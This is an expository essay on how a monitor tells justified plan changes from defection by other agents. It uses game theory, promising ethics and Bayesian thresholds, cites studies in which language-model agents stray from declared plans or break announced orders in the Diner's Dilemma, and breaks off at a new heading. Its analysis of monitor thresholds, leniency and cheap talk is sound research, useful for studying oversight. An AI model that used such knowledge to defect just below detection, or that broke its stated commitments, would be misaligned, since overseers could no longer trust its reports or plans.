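# Telling Justified Plan Changes from Defection When Monitoring Other Agents

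## What a monitor has to decide when an agent departs from its plan

People, companies and computer programs that depend on each other often announce what they will do so that others can plan around it, but sometimes they then do something else. A monitor, meaning the person or program that watches an agent and decides how to respond, has to judge whether the change had a good reason or is grounds to stop trusting the agent. Philosophers have studied this judgement through the ethics of promising, game theorists through repeated games, and computer scientists through coordinating teams of robots and software agents. Now that language models carry out long tasks with little supervision, the people who run them have to make it too.

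Take two delivery robots, A and B, which belong to different companies and share one charging bay at a depot. B has sent A a message that it will leave the bay at 10:00, and A has arranged its own charging and its afternoon deliveries around that time. At 10:00 B is still in the bay. B's message is its announced plan, and staying put is a deviation, an action that differs from the announced plan whatever the cause. At least six things could have happened:

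- The docking latch has jammed. B's software gave the command to leave at 10:00 and the robot did not move.
- At 9:58 a hospital ordered an urgent delivery, and B needs fifteen more minutes of charge to get there.
- The two companies understood the message differently. B's operators meant that charging would stop at 10:00 and undocking would follow, while A's operators expected an empty bay.
- B could never have left at 10:00. It arrived with a nearly flat battery, and anyone who had done the sum would have known it needed until 10:20.
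- The depot's dispatcher, who allots time in the bay, told B at 9:50 that it could stay, and the news has not reached A.
- B has all the charge it needs for its round. Its software keeps it in the bay because a fuller battery is worth something to B's owner and A's lost time is not.

Only the overstay for a fuller battery is a defection, meaning a deviation that benefits an agent at the expense of those who relied on its plan. A plan change is justified if the affected parties would accept it knowing the facts, as with the hospital order, or if someone entitled to permit it has done so, as with the dispatcher's permission. A's owner would presumably give up fifteen minutes for a hospital. The jammed latch, the muddled message and the bad arithmetic fall between defection and justified change, because nobody exploited A but there was no good reason to keep it waiting.

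Each cause calls for a different response. A jammed latch needs a technician, and a muddled message needs clearer wording. If B's operators are bad at arithmetic, A should add twenty minutes to each time estimate they give. None of these fixes helps against an agent that overstays on purpose. In that case A has to protect itself, perhaps by refusing to share the bay.

A, though, observes only that the bay is occupied at 10:00, and all six causes produce that observation. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) starts from this difficulty. An observer who sees every action of another agent still cannot see its internal state, and agents stray from the best route to a goal because they are pursuing several goals at once, plan badly, or have given up. An older paper on joint plans, *On Stable Multi-Agent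 Behavior in Face of Uncertainty* (2013), requires its detection algorithm to establish that a deviation has occurred, but expressly does not require it to identify the deviation.

People are in the same position with each other. Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, give the case of a hiker who abandons her companion halfway, either to join friends in a bar or because she is a doctor and a man has passed out. She walks away in both cases, and only the reason makes it acceptable or not. Small children may not weigh reasons in this way. When a puppet walked out on three-year-olds in the middle of a shared game, they reacted no differently if it left to help someone with an injury than if it left to play something else. Earlier experiments had found that children of that age do tell deliberate breaches from accidental ones. (There were only sixty children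 across the two conditions, so a modest difference could have escaped notice.)

### Why adherence is a poor measure of trustworthiness

If A bases its trust in B on how often B does what it announced, A treats all six causes of departure alike. Where researchers have been able to examine what produced such scores, they have found very different causes.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents solo tasks in web browsing, software repair and a simulated household, so the agents had nobody to cheat. Each agent wrote a plan, and a program then checked whether its actions included the declared steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the task. Agents followed long plans least often. On one web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4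 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. The test is strict, since one missing step fails the whole run. Even so, a monitor that treated every departure as bad faith would have condemned most of these agents for what was, in effect, a response to an ordinary obstacle.

Departing from a plan can also be the better choice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent that was told to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. With two of the four models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs followed it more closely, though that difference could be due to chance. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, which memorised solutions may partly explain. In the cases the researchers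 inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a wrong test and then kept trying to satisfy it without making progress. The researchers wrote the plan, so agents that departed from it were disobeying instructions rather than going back on a plan of their own. Still, an agent that sticks to a bad plan could score well on adherence while producing worse results.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five identical language models play the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' cost. The models announced their orders and then chose. Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcement 98.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 96.7% of the time, so by that measure they are about equally untrustworthy. The Llama agents, however, were breaking their word in order to cooperate.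 They announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each, out of the 3.00 they would have earned if everyone had always ordered the cheap dish. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every round and earned 2.00.

A better scorecard would record who gained. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, sort broken announcements into those that help the agent without hurting the group, those that help the agent and hurt the group, those that cost the agent and help the group, and those that help neither. They can do this because their games have fully specified payoffs, which A at the charging bay does not have. Sorting by results also doesn't reveal the motive. Suppose an agent backs out of a costly task in the hope that someone else will do it. This counts as helping itself without hurting the group if another player has announced that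 it will do the task, and as helping neither if nobody has, though the agent's motive may be the same. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a study of the party game Werewolf, does take motive into account. It compares an agent's vote with the one its recorded beliefs would suggest, and separates harmful departures from justified overrides and from strategic ones, such as a werewolf voting against a teammate to look innocent. This requires a record of what the agent believed, which a monitor outside the agent seldom has.

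### Forecasts, intentions and promises

How much reason A has to complain also depends on whether B's message was a forecast, a statement of intention or a promise. "B will leave at 10:00" could be any of these, and *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) sets out what a listener may expect from each.

A forecaster owes the listener sincerity, reasonable grounds and a warning if the forecast is about to fail, but not the result. If B's operators said only that the battery should be full by ten, and sent word when they saw it would not be, they have done their part. Someone who states an intention owes the same things, including notice of a change of mind. A promise goes further, because the speaker owes the act itself, and still owes it after a timely warning unless released by someone with the standing to cancel the obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008)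 quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's similar view that the person who receives a promise acquires temporary authority over what the promisor does in that one matter.

Owens argues that these are not three degrees of confidence. Suppose you would enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor expects me to be in bed for two days. That forecast may reassure you more than any stated intention of mine, yet I am free to go if I recover early. Owens is arguing against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who derives the duty to keep a promise from the expectations the promiser deliberately creates. For a monitor, this means that how likely B was to leave at 10:00 and whether B was bound to leave are separate questions, and B's past punctuality is evidence only about the likelihood.

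The theories differ on whether a misunderstanding can create a promise. Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident, because a promisor must intend to take on the obligation. He is answering the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought it enough to behave in a way that others would reasonably take as a promise. Atiyah's test looks easier to apply to robots, whose intentions are unclear, and Bergstra and Burgess (2008) argue that extending the notion of a promise to cover machines has practical value. A depot could avoid the dispute by giving forecasts and promises different message formats.

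Leaving unsettled whether announcements are binding can lead to unequal payoffs. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different developers in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and remained in the tenth.

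### False alarms, misses and the prisoner's dilemma

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it treats an innocent deviation as defection, as when A bars B from the bay over a jammed latch and loses a partner that would have kept its word. It commits a miss when it treats a defection as innocent, and B then learns that it can overstay without consequence. A stricter monitor generally has fewer misses but more false alarms. Pereira and colleagues set this trade-off in their detector with a threshold, the fraction of unhelpful actions the observer will tolerate before concluding that the other agent has given up. They describe it as a measure of patience. The right threshold can be calculated from how common defection is and how much harm each error does.

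Game theorists study the incentives behind this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B each have one turn in the bay every day, and each can hand over on time (cooperate) or overstay (defect). A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B hands over | B overstays |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overstays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by overstaying whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B hands over, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so two self-interested robots both overstay and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Any game has this structure if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the payoff for cooperating alone (0).

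When the situation repeats, overstaying today can lower B's payoff tomorrow. Let p be the probability that there will be another day, and suppose that A responds to a single defection by defecting forever. B can then expect 3/(1 − p) from always cooperating and 5 + p/(1 − p) from defecting now, so B does better by cooperating whenever p is above one half. Under a milder rule, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates on the first day and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

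All of this assumes that moves come out as the players intend and that everyone sees them correctly. Noise is random error in either the action or the report of it, such as a jammed latch or a faulty bay sensor. Tit-for-tat handles noise badly because a single error makes two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), their average score over a long game approaches that of two players choosing at random, (R + P + S + T)/4. With the numbers above, that is 2.25 instead of 3, however rare the errors are.

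The usual remedy is leniency, which means continuing to cooperate after a deviation instead of punishing it at once. A rule known as generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

which is as forgiving as a player can be without making stingier strategies profitable. For the payoffs in the table this comes to one defection in three. (The encyclopedia prints 25%, which does not match its own formula.) A longer memory helps as well. In a tournament where chance altered one move in ten, tit-for-tat finished sixth of twenty-one, behind a rule that waits for two defections in a row and behind two programs that estimated how responsive their opponent had been. But leniency suits only low levels of noise. As the error rate approaches one half, a move reveals almost nothing about the player, and the best reply is to defect every time.

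This model doesn't cover the hospital order. B stayed on purpose, so its choice wasn't an error, but it wasn't exploiting A either. In the bare game, that choice is still a defection. Results about noise therefore apply quite well to jammed latches and misread sensors, but much less reliably to agents that deviate deliberately and for good reason. Those agents need some way to communicate their reasons.

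### Announcements and explanations

B can send A two kinds of message. In an announcement, B states beforehand what it will do. In an explanation, which can come before or after the deviation, B gives its reason for departing from the announcement. A can check the announcement by looking at the bay at 10:00, but to check the explanation it would need the hospital's order record, the latch's fault log or a word from the dispatcher. These are verifiable evidence, meaning proof that a third party can check and that is hard to produce if the claim is false. Without such evidence the explanation is cheap talk, because a robot that merely wanted a fuller battery could send the same text.

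An early explanation is useful even if it is false, because A can then go and find another bay. It also meets the duty to warn that comes with a forecast or a stated intention, though a promise requires more. A monitor can't assume that evidence about announcements also applies to explanations. Neither of the two game experiments by Shi and colleagues includes a stage where an agent that broke its word can tell the others why.

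Several kinds of evidence bear on how monitors should decide. With mathematical models, researchers can calculate the consequences of given payoffs and error rates, but the rates must come from elsewhere. In a simulation, the programmer sets the true cause of every deviation and can count false alarms and misses exactly, but only for an invented world. Laboratory experiments show how people respond to broken promises and excuses, usually among strangers and for small sums. Experiments with language models show what particular models do under particular prompts, and those models soon go out of use. Historical records cover real stakes over many years but seldom include a reliable account of anyone's motives. Logs from monitors of deployed AI agents show how often alarms go off in ordinary work and, where someone has reviewed the alarms, how many were false. The logs show much less about misses,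 because a defection that nobody noticed leaves no alarm to review.

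## What theory says about false alarms and missed defections

How sure A should be before it bars B from the bay depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that B's overstay was a defection, given everything A has observed. If A punishes B, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If A lets the matter go, its expected loss is q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Punishing is the cheaper choice when q × C_miss exceeds (1 − q) × C_false, which rearranges to

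q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm and a missed defection are equally harmful, A should punish once defection is more likely than not. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, A should wait until it is 90% sure of defection.

### Why most flags can be wrong

To work out q, A has to combine the evidence about this overstay with how common defection is in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does this. Suppose that of 1,000 overstays, 50 are defections and 950 have innocent causes such as jammed latches, hospital orders and bad arithmetic. A's monitoring software flags 90% of the defections and 10% of the innocent overstays. (These rates are invented, and anyone running a real monitor would have to measure them.)

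| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defections | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Innocent overstays | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. The software classifies 90% of overstays correctly, but innocent overstays are so much more common than defections that the 10% it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of defections it catches.

Suppose that A loses 30 from a false alarm and 10 from a miss. The threshold is then 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, and the probability that a flagged overstay is a defection is less than half that. If A punished every flagged overstay, it would lose 2,900 from 95 false alarms and 5 misses. If it switched the software off and never punished anyone, it would lose 500 from 50 misses.

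The flags are still useful for deciding when to ask questions. If A ignores a flagged overstay, its expected loss is 0.32 × 10, or about 3.2, so learning the true cause is worth up to that much. For an unflagged overstay, the expected loss is about 0.06. A flag therefore makes an enquiry more than fifty times as valuable, provided A can rely on the answer.

Odds make it easier to see how much more evidence A would need before punishing. Before the flag, the odds of defection are 1 to 19. The software is nine times as likely to flag a defection as an innocent overstay, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 19. The 75% threshold corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. A second check of the same quality, perhaps on B's battery log, would bring the odds to 81 to 19 and justify punishment. The second check has to be independent of the first, so running the same software again on the same camera images would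 add nothing. A could also improve the software so that a single flag justified punishment, which would require it to flag fewer than about 1.6% of innocent overstays while still catching 90% of defections.

### How one accident sets off retaliation

So far A has made each decision in isolation, but A and B share the bay every day, and what A does today affects what B does tomorrow. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, set up a laboratory game with this structure. In one version, each player could pay 2 points to give the other 4, giving prisoner's dilemma payoffs of T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. With probability 1/8, the computer reversed a player's choice. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average.

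If two players always intend to cooperate but each action has a 1/8 chance of going wrong, the chance that all sixteen of their actions over eight rounds come out as intended is (7/8)^16, or about 12%. The first accident happens after about four rounds on average, so never forgiving a defection would end most relationships between well-meaning players.

Tit-for-tat is less drastic, since it punishes a defection only once, but two tit-for-tat players still get into trouble. Suppose both robots follow it and B's latch jams on day 2:

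| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hands over | hands over | overstays | hands over | overstays |
| B | hands over | overstays (latch jams) | hands over | overstays | hands over |

On day 3, A copies B's overstay from day 2, while B copies A's cooperation from the same day and hands over. On day 4 they swap roles, because each again copies what the other did last. Neither robot was trying to exploit the other, but they keep taking turns retaliating until another accident occurs.

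That second accident is as likely to make things worse as better. If the robot whose turn it is to overstay leaves by mistake, both have cooperated and cooperation resumes. If the other one stays by mistake, both keep overstaying until a third accident gets them back to taking turns. When errors are rare, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each robot cooperates half the time. Rarer errors delay the first breakdown but also the repairs, which is why even very rare errors do so much damage to tit-for-tat, as Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*.

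A formula from Sigmund, in *Game Dynamics and Social Learning*, part of the 2010 book *The Calculus of Selfishness*, covers a whole family of such rules. Suppose both players cooperate with probability u after the other has cooperated, and with probability v after the other has defected. If x is the long-run share of cooperative moves, then x must equal ux + v(1 − x), and therefore

x = v / (1 − u + v).

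For tit-for-tat with error rate e, u = 1 − e and v = e, so x = 1/2 for any e.

The outcome could be even worse in a charging bay. A jammed latch can keep a robot in the bay when it meant to leave, but hardly any fault will make a robot leave when it meant to stay. If none does, v is zero, and so is x. Sigmund works through this case too and finds that two tit-for-tat players eventually fall into mutual defection, and no further error can get them out.

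### How much forgiveness is safe

The formula also shows that if errors affect one action in a hundred, long-run cooperation rises from 50% to 98% when both players forgive half of all defections. This strategy is called generous tit-for-tat. A needs to know how often it can forgive defections before B can profit from them.

Let g be the probability that A forgives a defection, and suppose errors are rare and the relationship has no foreseeable end. If B cheats once and then behaves, it gains T − R today, but tomorrow A retaliates with probability 1 − g, which leaves B with S instead of R. This leaves B worse off overall as long as g is below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). If B cheats every day, it gets T when A forgives and P when A does not, which is worse than steady cooperation as long as g is below (R − P)/(T − P). A has to deter both plans, so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller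 of the two limits. This gives the formula for generous tit-for-tat, which *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) credits to Nowak and Sigmund.

With payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, both limits are one half, so A can forgive every second defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on cheating every day is still one half, but the limit on cheating once is one third, so A can forgive only one defection in three. Under these payoffs, overstaying occasionally is more tempting than overstaying every day.

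Frequent errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also lower the highest rate of forgiveness that is safe. In the game with payoffs 4, 2, 0 and −2, B gives up 2 today by cooperating, and gets it back only if A's behaviour tomorrow depends closely enough on what B chose today. Errors weaken that dependence. Under Sigmund's equations, the highest safe rate falls from one half to one third when one action in eight goes wrong, and to 24% if each round also has a one-in-eight chance of being the last. With the same chance of ending and an error rate above about 21%, even strict tit-for-tat gives B no reason to cooperate.

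These limits assume that players meet at random or in fixed pairs. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed players on a grid where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them. Using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, he found that the best rule forgave two defections in three, twice the usual limit. This is presumably because generous players on a grid mostly meet each other. According to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, which analyses a large number of computer tournaments, players should be more generous when there is noise and less generous when the game may end at any time.

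Instead of forgiving at random, A could overlook every first offence. A rule called tit-for-two-tats does this, retaliating only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation. It does resist a player that always defects, but a player that defects every second round never triggers retaliation. With payoffs of 4 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, that player would average 3 per round instead of the 2 it would get from honest cooperation. If A forgives at random, there is no day on which B can overstay and be sure of escaping retaliation.

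### Contrition

Unlike forgiveness, which relies on the injured side, contrite tit-for-tat relies on the side that made the mistake to accept one round of retaliation without hitting back. This requires the players to track whether each of them is in good or bad repute. (Game theorists call this "standing", which is unrelated to the standing to release someone from a promise.) A player falls into bad repute by defecting against a player in good repute, and recovers by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when it is in good repute and the other player is not.

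In the jammed latch example, B overstays by accident on day 2 and falls into bad repute. On day 3, A overstays in return but keeps its good repute because the retaliation is warranted. B hands over that day and recovers its good repute, and on day 4 both robots cooperate again. B doesn't need to prove that the latch jammed, because handing over on day 3 makes up for the overstay whatever its cause.

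All this depends on both robots knowing what happened. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) distinguishes errors of implementation, where a player does something it did not intend, from errors of perception, where the other player sees something that did not happen. Suppose B leaves on time but A's sensor reports that the bay is occupied. A now believes that B is in bad repute and retaliates. B knows that it did nothing wrong, so it treats A's move as an unprovoked defection and retaliates the next day. A sees this as a new offence, and the two end up taking turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) likewise found that contrite tit-for-tat recovers from errors of implementation much better than tit-for-tat when both players use it, but is vulnerable to errors of perception.

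Generosity doesn't require both agents to agree on what happened, so it is the safer choice with an unfamiliar partner. Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) found in tournaments and simulations that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster when the other players had adapted.

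They also tested a rule called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Two Pavlov players recover from an accident after one round of mutual defection. However, Pavlov cooperates every other round with a player that always defects. Sigmund calculated that a population of Pavlov players can keep such defectors out only if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. A benefit of 4 and a cost of 2 just fail to meet this condition.

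### Leniency changes how often agents defect

The calculation with 1,000 overstays held the number of defections fixed. But B's owner decides how often B overstays, and that decision depends on how A responds. The total of 500 for never punishing would last only until B's owner noticed that overstays went unpunished.

Suppose B's owner gains 6 from a fuller battery and loses 20 if B is banned from the bay for a day. The software still flags 90% of defections. If A imposes the ban after a fraction f of flags, B's owner loses an average of 0.9 × f × 20 per defection. This loss exceeds the gain of 6 when f is above one third, so A can deter defection by punishing slightly more than one flag in three.

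Suppose that A judges each case on its merits and punishes only when it is at least 75% sure. At first it never punishes, because a flag is only 32% likely to be right. B's owner sees this and overstays more often, which makes the flags more reliable. Defections keep rising until a flag is 75% likely to be right, which with this software happens when a quarter of all overstays are defections. If there are still 950 innocent overstays, there will be about 317 defections, and A will lose about 3,170. If A had instead committed to punishing one flag in three, or slightly more, it would have lost about 950 to some 32 false alarms and suffered hardly any defections.

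There is something uncomfortable about the cheaper policy. Once it works, nobody defects, so every flag is wrong and every ban falls on an innocent partner. Each time A is about to impose one, it would save money by letting B off, but if it did so regularly the defections would return. A has to bind itself in advance, perhaps by writing the rule into the software that books the bay. (If innocent robots suffer too much from the bans, A can also look for a better detector, or a milder penalty imposed more often.)

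The same thing happens more slowly when whole populations adapt. In simulations by Nowak and Sigmund that Brembs reviews, players copy whichever rules earn the most. Defectors usually take over first. A few tit-for-tat players can then displace them, and generous tit-for-tat later displaces tit-for-tat because it loses less to retaliation. In one long run, still more forgiving rules then drifted into the population, and defectors came back to exploit them. Brembs also describes models in which a defector leaves as soon as its partner stops cooperating. Retaliation stops being a deterrent if the defector can find a new partner quickly and easily, just as A cannot deter B by barring it from one bay if B can use another across the road.

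### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel in which punishment is necessary even though every firm knows that none has cheated. The firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high, but no firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but a low price can mean either that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of weeks before resuming the cartel.

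A firm that overproduces earns more this week but makes a price war more likely. For the cartel to hold, the extra profit from producing slightly more must exactly equal the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. No firm then has a reason to exceed its share. Green and Porter write that "No firm ever defects from the cartel". The firms can work this out themselves, so when the price drops, they know that demand was weak.

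By the threshold rule at the start of this section, the firms should do nothing, because the probability of defection is zero. Green and Porter argue that firms respond to the low price anyway because, if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it. During the price war, no firm can do better by producing less on its own, since the others are all producing at competitive levels. The punishment therefore sustains itself, which A's bans at the charging bay would not.

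In Green and Porter's worked example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods last forty weeks on average, so the firms have roughly one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in it. Deterring cheating this way costs them about a fifth of what the cartel would otherwise earn them over ordinary competition. Green and Porter report that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, which they regard as presumptive evidence that a real industry worked this way. A price war therefore need not mean to an outside observer that a cartel is collapsing.

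Arechar and colleagues make the same point about noisy games in general. If a player rewards cooperation and punishes defection but cannot see intentions, it has to punish some accidents, because otherwise the other player has no incentive to cooperate. How much it has to punish depends on how much information it has. Green and Porter's firms all sell the same product at the same price, so they can neither tell who overproduced nor punish one firm without hurting the rest. A has more information at the charging bay, because it knows which robot was in the way.

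### What more informative signals make possible

According to the folk theorem in game theory, players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if all the others turned against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes permanent cooperation. The original version of the theorem assumes that everyone sees exactly what everyone else has done.

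Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem can still hold when players see only a public signal that reflects their actions imperfectly. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same probability distribution of signals as a deviation by the other, so players can use the signals to distinguish between them statistically.

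Suppose three robots share the bay and the only public record is whether anyone overstayed that day. The group can't tell an overstay by B from one by C, so it can only punish everybody, as the cartel does. If the record also lists a suspect, and lists the right robot more often than not, the group can take a turn in the bay from that robot and give it to the others. An innocent robot will sometimes lose a turn this way, but another robot gains it, so the group as a whole loses little. Transferring a turn can deter overstaying as well as shutting down the whole bay does, with far less waste. The record doesn't have to prove guilt in any particular case, as long as it lists the guilty robot more often than the others over time.

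Telling players apart matters more as groups grow. If 500 robots each overstay by accident on 1% of days, an alarm that goes off whenever anyone overstays will sound on more than 99% of days, even if all the robots mean to comply. A robot that defects raises that figure by less than one percentage point, so collective punishment tied to the alarm can do little to deter it. Random audits of individual robots would work better.

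The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible but is a poor guide to which will occur. As Arechar and colleagues note, repeating a game never removes the equilibria of the single round, so two players who defect forever are also consistent with the theory. The theorem also requires patient players, and it guarantees nothing about partners who expect to meet only a few more times.

The 1994 result applies to signals that everybody sees. At the depot much of the information is private, because A can't read B's fault log and B can't read A's bay sensor. Cheap talk may be more useful there. When all players see the same signal, messages add no new equilibria in which players choose their moves without randomising. But Arechar and colleagues report that theorists have shown that communication enlarges the set of outcomes players can sustain when each has its own information.

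## What theory says about believing an explanation

How far A can rely on a message from B depends on what B gains if A believes it. If a misinformed A may do something that hurts B as well, B has a selfish reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject the common view that messages are worthless when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. They also reject the common view that players who can talk will always reach an efficient outcome.

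### How much an announcement can convey

Suppose B arrives at the bay needing between 0 and 60 minutes of charging, with every length equally likely. Only B knows the length. B sends A a message, and A decides when to come back. A wants to return just as B finishes, because it would have to queue if it came early and the bay would stand empty if it came late. B's owner would like A to return six minutes after B finishes.

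Exact figures don't work here, because B would add six minutes to each one if A took them at face value, and twelve if A subtracted six. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vague messages can still convey information. Suppose B chooses between "short", meaning under 18 minutes, and "long", meaning 18 to 60. A then comes back after 9 minutes or 39, the middle of each range. If B needs 10 minutes, it would like A to stay away for 16. Since 16 is closer to 9 than to 39, B truthfully reports "short". If B needs exactly 18 minutes, it would like A to stay away for 24, which is equally far from 9 and 39, so the boundary falls at 18. When B needs less than that, it would still like to exaggerate a little, but it could only do so by saying "long", which would bring A back further from the time B wants than "short" would.

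The more extra time B wants, the fewer distinct messages it can credibly send:

| Extra time B wants | Ranges B can credibly report (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0–4, 4–12, 12–24, 24–40, 40–60 |
| 4 minutes | 0–4, 4–24, 24–60 |
| 6 minutes | 0–18, 18–60 |
| 15 minutes or more | none |

The ranges widen towards the top because B is always tempted to overstate its need. A report that B needs little time is therefore more precise than a report that it needs a lot. Even the two-word language removes 63% of A's uncertainty, measured by the average squared error in A's return time. B's owner also loses from the vagueness. Before B knows how much charge it will need, its owner would prefer the finest set of messages, as A would, but once B is in the bay, it is again tempted to exaggerate.

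A could also ignore everything B sends. B would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, so A would be right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of this kind has one. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction when the two sides share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

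An unreliable channel can convey more than a reliable one. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) recount an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. She releases it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Its absence therefore reveals less, which can make her willing to send it when she would not send a reliable message. In the example with six extra minutes, random errors in one message out of 126 would reduce A's average squared error by about 3%, provided the robots adapted their language to the errors.

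In all these cases, A would know what to do if it knew one number. But Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study advice on problems with many possible actions and much uncertainty. They find an equilibrium in which cheap talk is efficient, but the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full control. A monitor that depends on an agent's superior knowledge could therefore get useful advice that always favours the agent.

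### Statements of intention

When B announces what it will do, A has to consider how the announcement affects B's incentives. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out.

Suppose the depot has a north bay and a south bay, equally good, and each robot only wants to avoid the other. B announces that it will take the north bay. If A believes this, it goes south, and B then wants to go north, so the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because a B that was really heading south would not want A to go there too. A can safely believe it. (If both robots announce "north" at the same moment, the messages cancel out, so it helps to settle who speaks first.)

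B's message "I will leave at 10:00" fails both tests if the robots meet only once and have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. B earns more by overstaying whether or not A believes the message, and B wants A to cooperate regardless of what B plans to do.

Repetition solves only part of this problem. If A will retaliate against an overstay and B cares enough about the future, B's best response is to leave on time, so its message is self-committing. But the message is still not self-signalling, because a B that plans to cheat tomorrow would also want A to trust it today. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The proposal would be self-signalling only if retaliation left the cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never begun to cooperate.

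The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990 with a version of the stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same announcement either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope has reason to be careful, because hunting stag is her better choice only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that Artemis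 will do the same.

Farrell replied that it matters whether Artemis decides what to hunt before or after she speaks. If she has already chosen rabbits, she has reason to lie. If she hasn't decided yet, and Calliope believes her when she says she will hunt stag, then stag becomes her own best choice. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students. When senders wrote their message before choosing, 90% of announcements of the cooperative move led both players to make it. When senders had to choose first, play was not dramatically different from play without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results more favourable to Aumann. If Farrell is right, A should ask for B's plan early, before B's software has fixed a schedule.

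### The excuse game

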